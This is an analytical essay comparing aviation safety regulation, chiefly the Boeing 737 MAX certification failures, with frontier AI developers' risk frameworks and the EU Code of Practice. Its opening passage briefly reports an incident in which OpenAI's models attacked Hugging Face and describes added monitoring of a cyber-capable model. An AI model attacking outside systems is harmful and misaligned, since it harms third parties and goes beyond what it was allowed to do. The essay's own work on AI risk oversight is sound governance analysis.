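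On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and to a separate incident in which its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

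On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of the company's models at that level. OpenAI had delayed the model's development and launch while it strengthened and tested safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New Model Meets Its ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Threshold*. The release began on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

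OpenAI arguably reduced this risk before release. It detected the capability early, stopped the work that lacked adequate controls, delayed the model's release, and restricted some of its functions. Like the airline's ban on landing in deep slush, the restriction reduces exposure to the hazard without removing it. The framework allows the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI judged that its safeguards were sufficient.

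The less favourable reading is that OpenAI violated its own framework, which called for a halt until the company had specified Critical-standard safeguards. Some work on Astra continued in August while OpenAI was still defining and introducing the controls. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but eleven days after the August warning it still described changes to the framework as something it would do.

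The release is easier to defend than the work in August. OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards for weeks, so the two days between designation and release were less hasty than they look. For August, it could argue that the halt did not apply until it had designated the model, or that its new security requirements counted as the specification. Neither argument is unreasonable given the framework's wording. But the framework also calls for extreme caution with models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical. And if the halt can wait for a formal designation, OpenAI could train a model past the Critical threshold before the rule takes effect.

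In either case, OpenAI decided when its limit applied and whether it had complied. An airline that rescores a 3A as a 2A also judges its own work, but a state inspector can examine how it reached the new score.

### When the hazard is already in service

A limit on risk is simplest to apply before an activity starts. Suppose engineers find that a part used in 400 aircraft already in service can crack without warning. Even if everyone agrees that the risk is intolerable, an airline still has to decide whether to operate tonight's flights.

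The FAA may let a newly found hazard remain while engineers work on a fix, but its aircraft certification branch has limits for continued operation during that time. In the air traffic organisation, the chief operating officer must either approve the interim measures and accept the risk or require the operation to stop.

Some latitude to keep operating makes sense because stopping can also be dangerous. For example, controllers could not safely switch off a faulty radar while using it to direct heavy traffic. The case for continuing is much weaker when stopping would only cost money, as with most grounded aircraft. An interim allowance is compatible with calling a risk intolerable only if the allowance has its own risk limit and an end date. Otherwise, a risk that nobody would have accepted at the outset becomes permanent because somebody found it late.

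AI developers may face this problem often. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's capability as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may reveal more capability later. A model judged to be below a threshold at release could therefore turn out to be above it. In its rules on safeguards, OpenAI promises to review the safeguards if they appear to be failing, but it does not give a deadline or a level of risk at which it would withdraw the model. A developer can withdraw a model effectively only while it controls access. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people can keep running their copies.

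### When the benefits are large

The rating on ICAO's matrix doesn't take benefits into account, so a risk rated 3A is intolerable whether the aeroplane is carrying skiers or a surgeon. ICAO does have organisations weigh benefits against costs when they choose among precautions, and it describes avoidance as giving up an activity whose risk exceeds its benefits.

Anthropic gives benefits a larger role. Its risk reports must explain whether the company believes that the benefits justify the risks it has identified, and why. A serious argument for this approach is that a rule based only on the risks of release ignores the harm that delaying a model can cause. OpenAI says that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so holding one back could leave hospitals exposed to attacks it would have helped prevent.

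But if a large enough benefit can justify any risk, no risk is intolerable in ICAO's sense, and the decision becomes a matter of weighing gains against losses. The developer would estimate both, while earning money from the benefits and leaving much of the risk to people who never agreed to it. A more convincing approach is to look first for a way to get the benefit at lower risk, as OpenAI did by giving Astra's strongest cyber functions only to selected testers. Where no such way exists, keeping an intolerable band means giving up some benefits, and the people who set the band have to be willing to do that.

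### When a less careful rival will go ahead anyway

Suppose a careless developer on its own creates a 10% chance of some catastrophe. A careful competitor adds one percentage point by staying in business, but the careless developer adopts the competitor's safety research, which lowers the risk by two points. The total is 9%, so the world would be less safe if the careful company paused. If the careless developer ignores the research, the total is 11% and a pause would help. These numbers are only illustrative, but the careless developer goes ahead in both cases, so that alone isn't enough to justify Anthropic staying in the race. Its argument depends on whether staying makes other developers safer.

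Any company can also use this argument. If five careful companies each add a percentage point and nobody learns from their research, the total reaches 15%, even though each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring any report that relies on the argument to compare the company with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

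OpenAI has a narrower clause, which lets it adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If the other developer had almost no safeguards, that last condition would require very little, and the main restraint would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

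The mountain airline could make the same argument about a careless competitor that would take its passengers if it stopped flying. That argument doesn't count in ICAO's matrix, and the airline can reasonably expect the competitor's state to ground unsafe flights. AI developers have no such assurance. Anthropic says the best remedy is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate. A developer that stopped under that arrangement would have some reason to expect its rivals to stop too.

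## What a regulator decides in certification, and how the Boeing 737 MAX approval failed

Boeing and Airbus must each get a type certificate before putting a new airliner into service, and both must meet the same published requirements.

The arrangement works only if those requirements fit the design and the regulator knows what the design does. The regulator did not know enough about the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes, less than five months apart, killed 346 people.

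### From application to certificate

In the United States, "any interested person may apply" for a type certificate, according to the rules reprinted in ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2024), a course from a trade association of repair stations. An aircraft manufacturer submits a form and a three-view drawing, so the FAA is involved long before the aircraft can fly. An application for an airliner is valid for five years. The requirements in force on the application date normally apply throughout, so the manufacturer doesn't have to redesign the aircraft whenever a rule changes.

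The FAA and the manufacturer then settle the certification basis, the list of requirements the design has to meet. For an airliner, most of these come from Part 25 of the federal aviation rules, the *Airworthiness Standards* for large aeroplanes. They also agree on a means of compliance for each requirement, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a test flight. The FAA publishes methods it will accept, but a manufacturer may propose another.

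The manufacturer does the work and submits the results, which is called the applicant's showing. Under section 21.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Issue of type certificate*, the FAA examines the design and, once the tests and inspections are complete, decides whether to make two findings: that the design meets the applicable requirements and, for aircraft only, that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its category. Because of the second finding, an aircraft design could meet every specific requirement and still be rejected.

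If the FAA makes both findings, it must issue the certificate. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* provides that the agency "shall issue" it, and section 21.21 entitles the applicant to it. The FAA cannot refuse on the grounds that the world has enough airliners, and a manufacturer cannot make up for a missing finding by pointing to the fuel its design would save.

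The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) follows much the same steps under Part 21 of Regulation (EU) No 748/2012. The applicant demonstrates compliance and declares that it has identified no feature that may make the aircraft unsafe. EASA then chooses which parts of the demonstration to verify, based on how novel, complex and critical each part is and how well the design organisation has performed before. It issues the certificate if it has found no non-compliance.

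Every aeroplane built to the certified design also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which requires someone to check that the factory built the aeroplane correctly.

### A public rule fixes the acceptable risk

Section 25.1309 of the American rules requires that the more harm a failure of an airliner's equipment or systems could do, the rarer it must be. This works like an airline's risk matrix, except that the manufacturer cannot adapt it to its own needs. The rule for small aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equipment, systems, and installations*, calls this a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" between probability and severity.

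The rule is written in words, and guidance gives those words numerical values. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to show compliance, but not the only one.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | What the rule requires | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause it | 1 in 1 billion |
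| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from accident records. According to EASA's guidance on its equivalent rule, airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The standard-setters wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion hours. The 100 is a round guess, but it is published, and every manufacturer has to work with the resulting limit.

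Suppose a new airliner has a computer that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps point the nose up or down. The computer relies on one sensor, which gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If a false reading could put the aeroplane into a dive the pilots cannot recover from, the failure is catastrophic. The design is then 10,000 times over the limit, and it also breaks the ban on single failures. The manufacturer could add a second sensor and have the computer ignore both when they disagree. If the sensors fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit.

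But if the engineers assume that pilots will notice the movement and stop it within a few seconds, the failure only adds to the crew's work. The engineers then class it as major, and one sensor is enough, even though the aeroplane is the same. The rule sets how rare a catastrophe must be, but the regulator still has to decide whether to believe the assumption about the pilots.

An earlier version of the rule, preserved in a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations, required a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable" but did not mention single failures. The FAA revised the section in August 2024 with a final rule in the Federal Register. The FAA's guidance had long included the ban on catastrophic single failures, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *System safety* already made it law for an airliner's wiring.

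### Where the rules do not fit

If the existing rules do not adequately cover a novel design feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it under section 21.16. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules, but the FAA has little service experience to base them on. In 2007 it wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. Two of those batteries failed in January 2013, and the FAA grounded the fleet. The later accident investigation found inadequate testing, lax FAA oversight and flawed technical assumptions, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

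A manufacturer may also meet the purpose of a rule without following its exact terms. For example, if a rule requires a separate warning light and the manufacturer's display gives the same warning in words, the FAA can find an equivalent level of safety. The manufacturer has to show that something else in the design compensates for the missing light.

An exemption releases the manufacturer from a rule altogether. The manufacturer must explain in a petition why the exemption would be in the public interest and would not harm safety. In 2023, Boeing sought a temporary exemption for the 737 MAX 7, a smaller version of the aeroplane, because its engine anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine inlet if pilots left it on in dry air. Boeing withdrew the petition in January 2024 after objections in Congress, and had to find an engineering solution before the MAX 7 could be certified.

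The regulator comes closest to accepting a residual risk itself when it grants an exemption. It decides that one company may run a particular risk for a particular reason, rather than checking the design against a limit set for everyone. Outsiders at least have a chance to object to the petition before the regulator decides.

### Reviewing only some changes

European air traffic control uses a more selective procedure. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which has applied since January 2020, requires a service provider to notify its authority of planned changes to its functional system, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that together provide the service. The authority then decides which changes to review. Its criteria must ensure that it reviews a change when the possible consequences are severe enough and the provider's safety argument is likely enough to be complex or unfamiliar.

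Suppose the mountain airport wants to close its control tower and have controllers in another city direct traffic using cameras. The authority would probably review that change, and the provider could not start using the new system until the authority had approved the argument that it was safe. The authority could also attach conditions or reject the argument. If the airport only replaces some headsets with a newer model, the authority may choose not to review the change. The provider can then make the change based on its own assessment, using procedures that the authority has approved.

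Choosing which changes to review lets the authority use its limited staff where they are most useful, without needing a detailed technical standard for every new idea. The weakness is that the authority chooses largely based on what the provider tells it. If the provider describes a remote tower as a routine replacement of windows by screens, the authority may never review it. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX.

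### Findings made by Boeing's own staff

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and US law allows it to delegate examination, testing and findings to qualified people outside the agency. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, the FAA gives this power to a company. Designated engineers whom Boeing pays make findings of compliance for the FAA, and they are supposed to judge their employer's design as the FAA would.

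The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the fullest technical account of how this worked on the MAX. The FAA commissioned it from a team with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, led by a former chairman of the US accident investigation board. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the team thought that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged. The team found that the FAA had not stayed engaged enough with the MAX.

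By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, according to an inspector general's audit reported in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included the flight-control and stabiliser plans that covered the function later implicated in both crashes. A small FAA office in the Seattle area made the certification findings that the agency had kept and also supervised Boeing's designees. The joint review found that the office was short of staff and that some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the MAX.

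The certification basis also made the aircraft harder to examine as a whole. Boeing applied in June 2012 to amend the type certificate of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967, instead of applying for a new one. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA reassesses the parts that change and any others the change affects. The rest may stay under older requirements, and a manufacturer can also keep an older requirement for a changed part if meeting the newest one would be impractical or add little safety. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, and its requirements dated from several points between 1967 and the 2010s.

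There is a reasonable case for this rule. Parts with 50 years of service may be safer than new ones, and manufacturers might never improve an old design if every improvement meant certifying the whole aeroplane again. The joint review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. It found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover how the changes interacted or how pilots would cope with them.

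### How Boeing assessed MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the stabiliser to bring the nose down. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the older 737, partly so that airlines would pay for little new training.

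MCAS began as a fairly mild function for sharp turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it needed more force, and raised its maximum stabiliser movement per activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. MCAS read the angle of attack from a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

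According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond promptly. As in the example of the stabiliser computer, the reliability the rule required of MCAS depended on what the engineers expected from the crew.

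FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. In a simulator in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the test mentioned in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but neither the committee nor Boeing could find a record that the company had told the FAA. Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX told the committee that he had learned of the result only in 2020.

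The slow response should have led Boeing to test the assumption properly. One response does not show how most pilots would behave, but a test pilot in a simulator has advantages over an airline crew with several alarms sounding.

After the first crash, Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS. Boeing acknowledged that its engineers had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure but had not analysed it in the assessment of single and multiple failures, "per Engineering judgment". They had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. They had finished the failure analysis before making MCAS more powerful and had not redone it, and the hazard table still described the earlier limits. Boeing maintained that it had broken no rule on any of these points.

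### What the FAA knew

The joint review found that Boeing had not presented MCAS as one complete function in the certification documents it gave the FAA. The information was spread over many documents, and Boeing had not updated some of them as the design changed. An FAA engineer could read one carefully without learning that readings from a single sensor could make MCAS repeatedly move the stabiliser by a large amount.

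The FAA relied on Boeing to point out significant changes, and Boeing did not flag MCAS, according to the Department of Transportation inspector general's findings as reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

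Pilots knew even less, because Boeing removed MCAS from the draft operating manual with the FAA's agreement. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the function either. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. In March 2022, a jury acquitted one of the two, the only individual prosecutors charged.

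Boeing also concealed a faulty alert from the FAA, airlines and pilots for over a year, according to DeFazio and Larsen, the chairs of the House committee and its aviation subcommittee. The alert should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the chairs wrote that it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped a crew work out which instruments to distrust.

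Delegation made these problems easier to miss, but it doesn't fully explain the failure. Even if the FAA had made every finding on MCAS itself, it might have reached the same result from the same fragmented documents. But if the designees had been free of pressure and able to talk openly to FAA engineers, they could have passed on what Boeing's formal submissions left out. The joint review reported signs of undue pressure on the designees and recommended that they be able to speak to the FAA without fear of punishment.

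### The decision to let the MAX keep flying

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the stabiliser moved uncontrollably, but it didn't mention MCAS by name.

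On 3 December, FAA engineers estimated the risk of leaving the software as it was. They used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), a procedure for calculating the risk from a fault in aircraft already in service. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unintended activation. They calculated that, even with the new instructions in force, the fault would cause 15.4 crashes and kill 2,921 people over the life of the fleet if the software was not fixed (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*).

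The FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive when a result exceeds 0.02, according to The Columbian. The MAX result was 770 times that threshold, but the FAA had already issued a directive in November. A review board in the FAA's Seattle certification office considered the analysis on 11 December, and the aircraft continued to fly. The agency expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019.

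The estimate of 15.4 crashes covers 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, but the FAA meant to accept the risk for only seven months. If the crashes were spread evenly, there would be one for roughly every 9,400 years of service by a single aircraft. The fleet had reached 387 aircraft by March 2019, and a fleet of that size would accumulate about 226 years of service in seven months. On that rough calculation, the chance of another crash before the fix was a little over 2%. Someone might have defended that as a short-term risk, much as the FAA lets other newly found hazards remain while engineers work on a remedy, but 2% is very high for an airliner with a known fault.

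The result depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one crew in ten failed to respond, instead of one in 100, the chance of a crash within the seven months would be about one in five. The FAA had little reason to be confident in the one-in-100 figure. By then, two airline crews were known to have encountered the fault, both in the same Lion Air aircraft. One landed safely, and the other crashed the next day. The FAA could argue that later crews had the new instructions, but it had no good measurements of how well crews would follow them in an emergency. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, had used the method on other cases. He told The Columbian that he once asked several FAA pilots for such a probability, got wildly different answers, and settled on one in 100.

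The House committee could not establish which senior FAA officials knew about the analysis. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, said he was not familiar with its details. He defended the decision to let the aircraft fly and told the committee's staff that the dependence on one sensor had not seriously concerned him, because the flight deck design relied on pilots to intervene. If he did not see the figures, the FAA's required process for escalating high risks to senior officials failed. *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports*, a news report on a later expert study of the method, quotes the panel's view that it is critical for senior leaders to understand such results.

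Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. MCAS had again acted on false sensor data. China grounded its MAX fleet on 11 March and EASA acted on 12 March, but the FAA waited until 13 March. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the agency was waiting for more detailed data, and that its managers had not overruled a recommendation to ground the aircraft. The delay may have followed FAA practice, but it left other regulators to act first, on less evidence.

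Missing information explains much of the original approval in 2017, but less of the decision in December 2018. By then the FAA knew that a false reading from one sensor had set off MCAS, and it had already decided that Boeing had to change the design. The main failure at that point was poor judgement, because the FAA still relied on pilots to make up for the fault, and nobody with enough authority seems to have questioned the 1 in 100 figure.

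The FAA has not been open about how it reached that judgement. Congress ordered an outside study of the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) reports that the FAA gave the study's experts a copy of the MAX analysis but declined to discuss it. The panel could therefore recommend improvements to the method but not comment on the MAX case, which had prompted the study. The panel also found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

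### Did the MAX comply with the rules?

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had met the regulations. The Department of Transportation OIG also found that they had followed the established process. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself is "fundamentally flawed". The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, which is harsher than the others, but it is based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

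A special committee appointed by the Transportation Department had taken a more favourable view in January 2020. It considered the certification system effective and thought that treating the MAX as an entirely new type would not necessarily have led to closer scrutiny. The system's record gives that view some support, since the joint review noted that US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. But a good average is weak evidence that the system can handle a new kind of design, in which software takes control from the pilots because of one bad sensor reading.

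It is unclear whether the MAX complied. The joint review said the scattered documents made it difficult to judge whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance, and it asked the FAA to re-examine three requirements. Boeing left single-sensor errors out of its failure analysis and could then say it had found no failure to comply, but following the process does not show that the design met the standard.

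Section 21.21 also required the FAA to find that no feature made the aircraft unsafe. The FAA could therefore have rejected MCAS even if it had met every specific requirement, but the agency had no reason to do so while it misunderstood MCAS. A general duty to look for unsafe features is useful against hazards that the rule-writers did not foresee, but only if someone examines the whole design for them.

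### The reforms and Boeing's delegated authority

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. FAA (2022) lists the safety issues the agency addressed, including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. The revised software compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It activates only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. According to HSToday, the FAA itself made the compliance findings for the redesign instead of delegating them to Boeing. It cleared the aircraft to fly again on 18 November 2020.

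Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month, and the president signed it on 27 December. The National Academies describe its aims as stronger direct oversight of certification by the FAA and new duties to report safety information. Several provisions answer particular failures in the MAX case:

- Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how a system that acts without a pilot's command works and how it can fail.
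- The FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance or the review of a safety assessment until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour, though routine tasks are exempt.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who make findings for it, and supervisors may not interfere with their work.
- Large manufacturers have to adopt a safety management system.

The duty to disclose and the check on assumptions about human behaviour probably matter most. If they had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had a clear legal duty to describe MCAS in full, and an FAA specialist would have had to ask why Boeing expected pilots to respond so quickly. Both requirements still depend on the FAA having specialists who can recognise a weak answer. The joint review had found very few experts in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, among the FAA's certification staff.

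Two of the 14 recommendations from the inspector general's 2021 audit were still open in June 2026, more than five years later. One is for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs. The other concerns the FAA group that assesses how pilots will operate an aircraft, the group that Boeing's technical pilots had misled.

Congress has also relaxed one of its own reforms. The 2020 act would have barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 without a modern system for prioritising alerts to the crew, which the 737 lacks. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then, so Congress exempted them and required other safety improvements instead. Legislators can argue that similar cockpits help pilots who switch between 737 versions, but Congress granted the exemption when the deadline began to threaten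 an aircraft programme.

The next serious failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737-9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. The certified design included the bolts, so even a perfect type certification would not have prevented the accident. Mike Whitaker, then FAA administrator, said it was "time to re-examine the delegation of authority", and the FAA said it was considering having an independent third party oversee Boeing's inspections and quality system. That October, the inspector general found that the FAA had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system was effective (Anchorage Daily News, *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog*, 2024).

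Boeing has nevertheless kept its delegated authority. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June, so the company's employees can keep making findings for the agency into 2028. An expert panel set up under the 2020 act had warned in February 2024 that some of these employees still feared retaliation for raising concerns. The renewal is easier to justify by the difficulty of quickly replacing the engineers who do this work than by any claim that the fear of retaliation is gone.

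The FAA has been more cautious about airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. It had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, it let the company issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA can now compare the defects its own inspectors find with those Boeing's staff report on the same production lines, and it can take the work back if Boeing's staff report suspiciously few.

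## How the EU Code of Practice has developers judge their own systemic risk

A company can sell a frontier AI model in the European Union without a type certificate or anything similar, but it must meet certain duties under the EU's AI Act. Most of the companies concerned have chosen to meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company writes its own test for how much systemic risk is acceptable, applies the test to its model, and sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models.

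The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires a developer to evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. It does not specify how much risk may remain afterwards. In July 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplied a procedure for deciding this. The Commission had appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting of the chapter.

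### Criteria that the developer writes

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice requires developers to examine four systemic risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Developers also have to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to critical infrastructure.

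For each of the four risks, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond anything the model has reached. This developer might set its first cyber tier at helping an amateur carry out known attacks, its second at finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and its third at attacking such systems without human help. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. For a risk outside the four, it may use another criterion if tiers don't suit the risk.

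The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable. It must also judge the overall systemic risk, whereas the airline with 30 routes did not have to add up its total risk.

The determination must also include a safety margin. Suppose the second cyber tier starts when a model succeeds at half of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and this model succeeds at 42%. The testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, its capabilities may improve after the assessment, and attackers may bypass its filters. If the developer adds a margin of ten percentage points to cover these possibilities, it has to treat the model as having reached the second tier. These numbers are illustrative, and the chapter requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk.

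Under the Code, the developer writes the criteria for accepting systemic risk, chooses the safety margin and applies both. However, it cannot drop a named risk or use a risk tier that nobody could measure, and it must write down its reasoning. Its methods must generally be state of the art, which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so matching competitors' methods is not enough.

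But the glossary does not define "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria as the ones a developer uses to decide whether its risks are acceptable, so the developer still makes the judgment. A risk estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore get the same test results and reach opposite decisions while both following the chapter. Boeing and Airbus could not do that with a catastrophic system failure, because both have to work with the same published limit.

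### Deciding whether to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. In principle, the rule therefore applies even to a model that only the developer's own staff can access.

If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment before going on. This matches what ICAO means by "intolerable".

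Commitment 4 makes no exception for models with large benefits or for developers with careless rivals. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which makes allowance for rivals. A developer might try to get around this by writing criteria that count only the risk it adds to what rivals already impose. The chapter doesn't expressly forbid that, but the developer would still have to persuade the AI Office that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and the existence of a worse model elsewhere does little to show that.

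### From framework to Model Report

The developer in the example has to notify the Commission once it knows it is building one of the most advanced models. It puts its criteria into a Safety and Security Framework, which is another name for its frontier framework. In the framework, the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and state whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences the decision to proceed. A company may give an outside body a part in that decision, or it may state that no outsider has one.

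The developer runs quick tests during training, at points it has chosen in advance, and a full assessment before launch. Suppose it finds that the model is in the second cyber tier and poses an unacceptable risk. It adds filters, limits the most advanced functions to customers it has vetted, and tests whether attackers can defeat these measures. It then repeats the assessment, finds the remaining risk acceptable and decides to launch.

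Only then does it owe the AI Office an account of this particular model, called the Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires three things on the reasons for proceeding:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the company made the decision, including whether outside actors informed it, and whether and how independent evaluators did.

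The second item resembles the conditions attached to the mountain airline's landings. The third requires disclosure but not consultation, so a developer that consulted nobody can comply by saying so.

The report must also contain the relevant test results, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples make it harder for a developer to show the regulator only favorable cases, although the developer still chose most of the tests. The AI Office gets all this in one report, or through references to reports it already has, whereas Boeing's account of MCAS was scattered.

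| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company gives its framework internal approval | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch |
| The AI Office gets the unredacted framework | Within five business days of that approval |
| The company completes the full assessment and decides | Before launch |
| The AI Office gets the Model Report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
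| The AI Office gets any update to the report | Within five business days of the company's approving it |
| The company updates the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions such as an unchanged model |

The AI Office may first see the Model Report on the day of the launch. If it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, it may receive the full report three weeks after the launch, as long as the developer first sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The public may already be using the model during those three weeks.

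After launch, the developer must revise the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. If it plans to change the model in a way that calls for a new report, it must finish the new assessment before users get the change. It has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete other revisions.

### Who answers for the risk inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a developer to allocate responsibility for systemic risk across its organisation and describes an arrangement that will normally satisfy this requirement. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk. The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, conducts the risk assessments and is not also in charge of research or products. Internal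 auditors tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate. Smaller companies may use a simpler arrangement.

The rule on the chief risk officer is firmer than its counterpart in aviation, where ICAO only asks organisations to keep the safety manager out of service delivery where possible. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. As one example of a healthy risk culture, the chapter lists not retaliating against staff who take well-founded concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. This is not a separate duty, but Boeing's designees could have benefited from similar protection.

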